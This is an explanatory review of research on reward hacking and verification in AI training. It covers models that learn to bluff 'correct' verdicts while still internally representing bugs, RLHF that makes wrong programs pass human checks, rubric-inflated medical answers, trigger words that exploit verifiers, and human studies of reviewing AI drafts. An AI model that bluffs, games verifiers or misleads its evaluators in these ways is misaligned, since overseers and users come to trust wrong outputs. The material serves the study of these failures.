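Using this method would require knowing what evaluators believe. Small mistakes about their beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, as long as the feedback is not ambiguous. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has beliefs about every possible state of a complicated computer system. The method also treats people's choices as more consistent than they are. The examples prove that evaluators' limited view alone can cause both failures, but they do not show how often this happens in commercial training.

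### When bluffing pays more than finding a bug

The theorem on RLHF describes the end result of training with unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens during training when a model is rewarded for a verdict that no checker can confirm.

The main example is a model that must classify a computer program as "correct" or "buggy". If it outputs "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. No test can confirm the answer "correct". The model receives a reward of *r* for a valid counterexample, zero for an invalid one, and *b* for "correct", regardless of the program.

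Calling a buggy program correct is a *bluff*, and it always pays *b*. Answering "buggy" with a counterexample is an *attempt*. If a share *p* of the model's counterexamples work, an attempt pays *pr* on average. Suppose the model gives *n* answers about the same buggy program, of which *k* are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The average reward is then (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Bottman and Oblomkov use a version of GRPO in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, so on average:

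- a bluff's advantage is (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)
- an attempt's advantage is *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

The mix of answers affects the size of the advantages but not their signs. Training favours bluffs when *b* is greater than *pr* and attempts when it is smaller. A simple prediction follows: the model should stay honest if the ratio *pr*/*b* is above 1 and learn to bluff if it is below 1. (Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, shifts this threshold.)

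One of the coding models in the study had a success rate of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If a valid counterexample gets a reward of 1, an attempt to find one gets 0.735 on average. If answering "correct" gets 0.8, the ratio of the first reward to the second is 0.92. In a group of eight answers with four bluffs, each bluff then has an average advantage of +0.03, so bluffing increases. If "correct" gets 0.6, the ratio is 1.23 and the bluff's average advantage becomes −0.07.

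The designer can't solve the problem by giving no reward for the answer "correct", because every answer about a correct program would then score zero and the model would learn nothing from correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on buggy programs, which has a similar effect. Within 30 steps, it called every correct program buggy.

### Three tasks and a simple prediction

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on three tasks that share this structure.

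| Task | Answer that pays without a check | Attempt that a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Code | "Correct" | "Buggy", with a counterexample |
| Datalog | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Underivable", with a list of everything that can be derived |
| School mathematics | "I don't know" | A numerical answer |

The code task used short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one small change that introduced a bug. In the Datalog task, the model had to say whether a goal followed from given facts and rules, written in a simple logic language. A checker could confirm either answer in Datalog, but the researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims of "derivable" to imitate the code task under controlled conditions.

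In the mathematics task, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ. Adding λ to all three scores changes none of the advantages and puts the task in the same form as the others, with *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ. The threshold is λ = *p*/(1 − *p*), or 2.34 for a model that is right 70.1% of the time. Bluffing here means claiming not to know an answer that the model could have found. With a penalty four times the threshold, the model answered "I don't know" on at least 99% of the test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training. With a penalty one quarter of the threshold, it gave that answer on at most 3%.

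The researchers counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up honest at most 20% of the time. On the code task, honesty is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy. Every run that started with a ratio of 0.80 or below collapsed, and none that started above 1 did. The simple prediction is less accurate between 0.80 and 1, and it fails to predict two effects above 1.

### A race between bluffing and skill

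A run can start below the threshold and still recover, because *p* changes during training. The checker rewards only valid counterexamples, so the model gets better at finding them. In the worked example with *b* = 0.8, bluffing stops earning more reward than attempting once the success rate rises from 0.735 to above 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because bluffs are replacing attempts in the meantime, and a model that makes no attempts can't improve at them.

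The effect was clearest on Datalog, in four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95. The model began with a success rate of 77% and needed about 81% for honesty to yield more reward than dishonesty. Honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. By the end of training, the success rate was 86% to 87%, and honesty had recovered to between 68% and 85%.

To test whether the improvement in skill was responsible, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery. It gave an honest verdict a reward of *r* with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was therefore the same at the start, but the model could not increase it by getting better at producing valid evidence. Below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five survived, two ended in between, and two collapsed.

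The researchers also built a mathematical model of the race and recorded its prediction for a harder Datalog task before those runs finished. It predicted that each run with a checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving at a ratio of 0.92, and none of the three survived. They still ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with almost 0% under the lottery. The mathematical model had correctly predicted that they would stay more honest than the lottery runs.

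Both coding models collapsed at a ratio of 0.95, in one run each, so the worked example, with a ratio of 0.92, would probably collapse too.

### Why honesty can fall before it rises

Training on correct programs also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs "correct". When a program is correct, that is the right answer, so training reinforces it, and the model uses the same word when it bluffs about a buggy program. The simple prediction that, above the threshold, honesty should rise from the start omits this effect because it covers only buggy programs.

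Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

*pr*/*b* > 1 + κ

where κ is the pull from correct programs and *p* now gives more weight to programs on which the model is still undecided. On the code task, κ is the product of two numbers. One measures how undecided the model is about correct programs compared with buggy ones. The other measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. Both were close to 1 before training, so the ratio needed to be about 2.1 (using the ordinary success rate) for honesty to rise immediately. As the model becomes sure about the correct programs, their pull fades and the requirement falls back towards 1.

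A run that starts with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore dip and then recover. The run closest to the worked example with *b* = 0.6 had a ratio of 1.25. The model called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 0% after 30 steps, and 39% after 100 steps, when the run ended. Anyone who looked only at step 40 would have concluded that the reward had failed. On the easier of the two Datalog tasks, the dip at the same ratio was much smaller, from 99% to no lower than 91%.

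### Paying too much for bugs

A designer might set a very high reward for counterexamples to avoid the bluffing that a low one leads to, but this would also make the model more likely to call correct programs buggy. The simple prediction misses this effect, which arises because what the model learns from each kind of program affects how it judges the other. From measurements taken before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the tendency to call correct programs buggy would become stronger than the tendency to bluff at a ratio of about 2.2. They then trained both coding models at ratios of 2 and 3.

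| Starting ratio | Coder 3B: buggy programs called buggy | Coder 3B: correct programs called correct | Phi-3.5: buggy programs called buggy | Phi-3.5: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

(The results are from step 100, except for Phi-3.5 at 1.25, which ran for 200 steps.)

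At a ratio of 3, the models found most of the bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. On an even mix of programs, the first model's accuracy was 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. A developer who tracked only how many bugs the model found would have chosen the highest reward and ended up with a less accurate model than the original.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for supported answers and reducing it once the model's skill has improved. On the harder Datalog task, they first rewarded only answers with valid evidence, which raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to reward settings at which the original model had a ratio of 0.92. The prepared model ended 78% to 82% honest in three runs, while the original model, trained with those settings from the start, ended at 20% to 47%. The preparatory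 reward works on Datalog because a checker can confirm both answers. For code, a designer would have to start with a higher reward for counterexamples instead, but the ceiling leaves little room for that.

### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that calls every program correct may have lost the ability to recognise bugs, or it may still have the ability and not use it. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this on Datalog with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and then applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed. When one derivable and one underivable problem were picked at random, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the difference but no longer reported it, which is why the researchers call the behaviour bluffing.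 However, the scores of underivable problems had shifted, so the probe's original cut-off misclassified most of them as derivable. Anyone using such a probe to catch bluffs would have to recalibrate it on problems with known answers.

All these experiments used small open models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and at most 200 training steps. The code results come from one run at each ratio, and they show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2. The code reward was also harsher than a typical one, because it credited every bluff. A real reward would run the available tests, so it would credit a bluff only when the tests missed the bug. Developers can check whether the rule holds for a larger model by measuring its success rate before training, then comparing the predicted result with what happens.

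## Experiments on whether training makes remaining errors harder to find

The number of errors that get past a checker depends on how many there are and how often the checker misses one:

undetected errors = error rate × miss rate

Training can reduce how often a model is wrong but increase the share of its errors that people miss. Suppose a model gives 30 wrong answers in 100 before training, and people miss a third of them. After training, it gives 15, but people miss two thirds. In both cases, 10 wrong answers get through. To test whether this happens, researchers need people to judge the model's answers from before and after training, and they need to know which answers are wrong.

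### Wrong answers that people accept more often

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment on two tasks. In the programming task, a model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the roughly 34 tests for that problem. In the reading task, the model gets a question about a long story and two possible answers, and it has to choose one and argue for it.

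For programming, Wen and colleagues based the training reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept to simple inputs. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule matched people's verdicts nearly as well as people matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). For reading questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on general ratings of chatbot answers and the other on people's verdicts on this kind of question.

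Ten students with Python experience then judged the programs, and 35 experienced readers judged the answers. They had 10 minutes per program or 3 minutes per answer and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output was produced before or after training.

| | Programming | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +14.3 points | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
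| Change in correctness | Little | Little | Little |
| False positive rate | 29.6% → 47.9% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% → 45.7% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |

The false positive rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed.

In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students had to rely more on their tests.

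### Stories that the model could not read

The reading results have a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story.

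Under these conditions, the model usually can't learn which answer is right, and the reward model can't favour right answers. Training can improve little besides how convincing the argument sounds. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

The researchers then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

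When Fluri and colleagues shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50% but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered. They did not have the computing budget to test the two separately, since each run with full stories took eight graphics processors about three days.

Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the 28% of answers that are still wrong harder to spot. The gain in accuracy limits how many errors people could miss. If people miss 47% of the untrained model's errors, as they did in Wen's experiment, about 24 wrong answers in every 100 answers go unnoticed before training. After training, only 28 in 100 are wrong, so more would go unnoticed than before only if people missed over 85% of them.

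Wen told Fluri and colleagues that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Fluri and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information. The reading experiment is still informative about cases where neither the model nor the judge can know the answer, such as a forecast in a briefing. But a developer training a model to answer questions about a text would normally supply the text.

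### What remains of the programming result

Fluri and colleagues did not rerun the programming task, but they found a milder version of the same problem. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each answer to 384 tokens. A tight limit encourages dense code, which may be one reason the trained model's programs were harder to read.

The length limits are a weaker explanation for why wrong programs passed the students' tests. Training ran each program and rewarded it for passing two easy tests, whether or not it worked on harder inputs. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. If those runs had the same length limits, the limits alone can't have caused the rise in false positives.

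The students put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

Before training, the model solved about 35% of the problems. If 65 of every 100 programs were wrong both before and after training, people would have accepted about 19 of them before and 31 after. This is reasonably good evidence that a model can adapt to a particular habit of its checkers. It is weaker evidence about commercial training, because the model had only 7 billion parameters and developers can run far more than two tests per program.

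### Fewer errors, but harder to spot

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that answer questions about images. They first measured how hard different errors are to see by giving volunteers 20 seconds to decide whether a statement matched an image. Five people judged each statement. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, four of five rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only one of five rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

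The resulting dataset, ITHV, has 2,728 items, of which 1,114 involve "obvious" errors and 715 involve "elusive" ones. At least 80% of people caught each obvious error. At most 40% caught each elusive error, or at most 60% if people took a long time.

Pang and colleagues trained three models on these questions with DAPO, a method related to GRPO, and rewarded correct answers. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the error rate on test questions fell from 39.3% to 22.7%. Wrong answers fell by 58% on the obvious questions and by 36% on the elusive ones. Assuming the test questions had the same mix as the full dataset, elusive questions rose from 48% to 59% of the wrong answers in these two groups. Their share rose because training removed a larger proportion of the obvious errors, although it reduced both kinds.

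The researchers also had the model describe images before and after training. They picked 100 sentences with errors from each version, mixed them with some accurate sentences, and showed them to ten people. People caught 70% of the errors from the untrained model and 60% of those from the trained one.

Pang and colleagues then changed the reward to penalise the errors that people tend to miss. If *aᵢ* is the share of people who judged item *i* correctly, the weighted risk is:

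L = (1/N) × Σ (1 − *aᵢ*) × (probability that the model gets item *i* wrong)

The sum covers the N items with human data. An error that everybody catches adds nothing to the risk, and one that everybody misses counts in full. During training, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −μ(1 − *aᵢ*). The penalty strength μ rises when the risk is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. With μ at its starting value of 0.5, a wrong answer about the boat's material scores −0.4, and one about the sky scores −0.1.

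Standard GRPO would cancel this weighting because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows with the penalty. If two of eight answers are right, it gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 on both questions. Pang and colleagues subtract the average without dividing, which gives +1.05 for the boat question and +0.83 for the sky question, before they double both.

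With the new reward, the model's accuracy on elusive questions was 65%, compared with 57% after ordinary training. In the human test, people caught 77.2% of its errors. Multiplying the error rates by the miss rates gives a rough idea of the combined effect:

| Version of the model | Error rate | People's miss rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3% | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| After ordinary training | 22.7% | 40.0% | 9.1% |
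| After training with the added penalty | 21.0% | 22.8% | 4.8% |

The number of undetected errors can therefore fall even as each remaining error becomes harder to find. On these figures, ordinary training would have increased that number only if people had missed more than 52% of the remaining errors.

The products of the two rates are only illustrative because the rates come from different tasks. The error rates were measured on ITHV's questions, but people judged sentences from free descriptions. The prompt for those descriptions told the model to describe the image "boldly" and make specific guesses about unclear details, which produces errors that an ordinary prompt might not. Nobody measured how often the descriptions were wrong overall.

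The human test was also small. If a sentence's difficulty mainly determines whether people catch its error, the sample is effectively 100 sentences per model, and the drop from 70% to 60% could easily be chance. The 17-point gap between the two training methods is harder to explain that way. However, given the mix of errors, we would not expect people to catch a larger share of errors after training with the penalty than before any training. By the same calculation as before, elusive questions still made up 55% of the wrong answers after training with the penalty, compared with 48% before any training.

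The test also has some verification bias, because the researchers could show people only the errors they had found themselves. If ordinary training produced more errors that the researchers missed, the true detection rate fell by more than 10 points.

The method still requires a full check, with a reference answer for every training question, and it also needs human data showing which errors are hard to see. It adds a way to give the reference answers the most weight where users are least able to check for themselves.

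### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A rubric covers only the criteria it lists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the rest of an answer when a model trains on rubric scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The verifier was a stronger model that agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on 92% of criteria.

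The panel then compared answers from before and after training in two ways. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
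| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things that should be present, such as a fact, a warning or a list of symptoms. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

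Factual correctness seems to have fallen mainly because answers made more claims, rather than because each claim became less reliable. The judges' instructions tied the rating to the number of false claims, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if its error rate is the same. When answers to a question met more of the "present" criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

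Even so, a longer answer makes errors harder to find. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong and a reader has time to check 10 at random. An answer with 20 claims has one error on average, and the reader has a 50% chance of finding it. An answer with 55 claims has nearly three, and the reader has only an 18% chance of finding each one, although no single claim is harder to check.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this only with AI judges, not human readers. The judges may share a bias against long answers that patients or doctors would not have. They also ran each training setup only once. The effect was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, where the same training lowered the overall rating by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

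### Training that removed false claims

Other rewards have made answers shorter and more accurate. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the contradiction check from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

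The reward ignored claims that no document addressed, but the evaluation counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved evidence supported it. If the model had replaced contradicted claims with uncheckable ones, the number of incorrect claims would therefore have stayed high. At least in the biographies, the model mostly deleted the contradicted claims instead.

The same researchers also trained the model with two other rewards. Training with an AI judge's rating of overall quality raised the average share of incorrect claims on two sets of long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%, while training with the contradiction check lowered it to 37.5%. VeriScore, which rewards the share of supported claims, lowered it to 40.6% but made the model's answers less useful. The model's win rate on a general chat benchmark fell from 54.7% to 42.2% with VeriScore, compared with 53.9% with the contradiction check.

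After training, the model was more likely to say it didn't know the answer to a short factual question. In one test, it declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was right about as often as before training, so it had not lost factual knowledge.

These results depended on the penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. When the researchers weakened it, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers. They did not ask people to look for the remaining errors, so the results don't show whether five errors among 14 claims are harder or easier to spot than 21 among 30.

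### Random errors and blind spots

Some verifiers make many mistakes but still improve the models trained with them. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 on difficult HealthBench questions before training. Training with either of two Gemma models as the verifier raised the score to 0.34, though one agreed with stronger judges on 85% of criteria and the other on 79%. A verifier that agreed on only 65% still raised it to 0.29. But another that agreed on 77% lowered it to 0.08, and the researchers could not establish why.

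Those scores do not rule out the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The final judges applied the same type of rubric as the training verifiers, so a model that covered more criteria but became worse in other ways would still have scored well. In the finance and legal runs, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. The researchers say they did not test whether models were exploiting biases in the verifiers.

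Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey that the type of error matters more than the overall error rate. An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, so every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. It is *systematic* if it also depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly, but it can raise its average reward only by being right more often. In general, the difference is:

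1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under accurate rewards. When the researchers reversed half of the rewards, correct and incorrect answers earned the same reward on average, and the model did not learn. Another model's training collapsed with random errors in only 30% of the rewards.

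Suppose a different verifier also accepts 20% of wrong answers, but exactly those that cite a source. The model can earn the full reward on any question by adding a citation, which is much easier than working out the answer. As it cites more often, the false positive rate climbs from 20% towards 100%, although the verifier has not changed. Measuring the false positive rate before training would not distinguish this verifier from the random one.

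*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied such errors by building them into a verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that, on arithmetic tasks, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with an accurate verifier. When the verifier also accepted any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it also accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", instead of those containing "python", accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

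The harm depended on how much more reward the model got from using the trigger than from an ordinary answer, multiplied by how often it used the trigger before training. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because ordinary answers brought enough reward. The threshold for bluffing works similarly.

A blind spot can also exist without a model exploiting it. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, weak tests for programming problems passed some wrong programs and inflated the training reward. But accuracy on other problems did not fall, and these false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

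People's checking habits can create blind spots too. A student who tries only small inputs will miss the same kinds of bugs every time, and Wen's two-test setup rewarded programs that had those bugs. An answer with false claims can still score well under a rubric that barely penalizes them, even if the verifier applies every criterion correctly. Averaging verdicts from more students or judges would reduce random errors but not these consistent ones.

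Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the medical model with a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the verifier that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Random errors by the verifier could also produce this rise. Once a model stops improving, it meets few new criteria, so random errors make up more of the new passes. But random errors would not cause the weaker verifier's scores to keep rising after the panel's had levelled off, so that is stronger evidence that the model was exploiting a blind spot. The model's HealthBench score also peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger verifier, it was still 0.316 at step 450.

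The verifier made three kinds of mistake. It gave credit when an answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion, when the answer only implied a required claim, and when the answer made a related point instead of the required one. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so switching to it reduces them but doesn't eliminate them.

Developers may be able to notice this kind of problem without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. Under the weaker verifier, that likelihood stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the verifier's scores kept rising. But the measure uses the same rubric as the reward, so it can't detect a decline in qualities that the rubric leaves out.

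## How people check and edit AI drafts

To fix an error in an AI draft, a reviewer has to decide to check, choose what to check, produce evidence that would expose the error, recognise what the evidence means, and correct the draft. If any of these five steps fails, the error survives. A reviewer who succeeds at each step 85% of the time therefore fixes only 44% of errors (0.85⁵).

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

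In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as each worked with an AI coding agent on six short tasks. The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code. It was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the provided checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

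In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%.

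| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the provided checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants rarely skipped checking. Most failures came from choosing the wrong thing to check, and in 34 of the 43 failures the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. This left the agent to decide what might be wrong, even though it looked like a check. Participants produced revealing evidence in 35 tasks, recognised the defect in 30 of them, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by reading and editing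 the code. A reminder to "check the output" could have directly helped only the six reviews that relied on the provided checks.

How often participants fixed a defect depended heavily on its type. Nine of twelve fixed the refund error, but only one of twelve fixed a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Fix rates also rose with skill, from 17% of the silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

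Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers find more defects.

### Better checks in the second round

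Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

They went beyond the provided checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, so they did not check more often in the second. But they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 second-round tasks where they had produced evidence revealing it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. They also produced such evidence more often, in 57% of tasks instead of 42%, although that increase could be chance (p = 0.078). The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice.

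Participants' confidence poorly predicted the result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher for the one they caught.

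A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure.

The other participants, who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round, caught 39% of the silent defects. If a failure made people more attentive and one success only cancelled that increase, the catch rate after the success should have been about 39%, but it was 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at first, or much of the drop comes from chance and differences between the groups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

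The experiment used short tasks, planted defects and participants aged 19 to 35. The participants knew that the researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual. But nothing important depended on their code, and one said that the tasks "felt low stakes". The counts for each step are approximate. One researcher classified all the participants' messages and tests, and a second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first on 75% of those.

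### When leaving text alone makes sense

Nobody can check everything, so an uncorrected error isn't always a mistake by the reviewer. A check is worth making if:

probability of an error × chance that the check exposes it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose each check takes a doctor one minute, which costs $3. An AI-drafted reply to a patient has a 5% chance of containing an awkward pleasantry that would do $2 of harm. Rereading would catch it 90% of the time, so that check is worth 9 cents and the doctor should skip it. The same reply has a 1% chance of giving a wrong dose, with an average harm of $5,000. Looking up the dose would also catch the error 90% of the time, so that check is worth $45. But if the doctor only rereads the sentence for sense, with a 1% chance of noticing the wrong number, the check is worth 50 cents, less than the time it takes. The programmers who only reran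 the supplied example made this kind of check.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, including students and working professionals, about when they check its output. Several said they deliberately limited their checking. One would not use AI output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Another checked the AI's work at first and stopped after it had done well for a while. Others did not notice at the time that they weren't checking. One realised it only after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

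Someone who skips checks to save effort differs from someone who fails to notice a problem in knowing about the risk. In the programming experiment, most participants who handed in defective code were confident that it met every requirement, so they had not knowingly accepted a defect. But saving effort can also lead people to miss problems. Someone who considers a task unimportant may test the work lightly, find nothing wrong, and conclude that it is correct.

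Doctors seem to use and edit AI-drafted replies to patients selectively. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts went unused for reasons unrelated to their quality. In live trials elsewhere, clinicians had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

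*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 10,679 replies to patients. In the study's examples, doctors kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance. That is a sensible division of effort, but the examples don't show how often doctors did this or whether their changes caught every error. Doctors with access to the drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

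### What clinicians change in AI notes

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the medical note. The clinician was in the room and can easily check many of the note's facts from memory.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the AI drafts of 200 notes with the final versions by 73 clinicians at one Californian health system. They classified 713 edits, many of them in more than one category.

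| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Choice between medical and everyday words | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

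Most edits changed clinical content. One clinician, for example, replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. Edits to reasoning are harder to identify because the figures have no separate category for them. Some edits weakened a causal claim, for instance from "due to" to "likely due to", and some of the edits to diagnoses may also have changed the reasoning.

The table doesn't show which errors remained, because Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. They also selected only notes that clinicians had edited. Clinicians might rarely edit one type of content because the AI gets it right or because they seldom check it. This is verification bias, which also affects studies of medical tests when only some patients get a biopsy to confirm their result.

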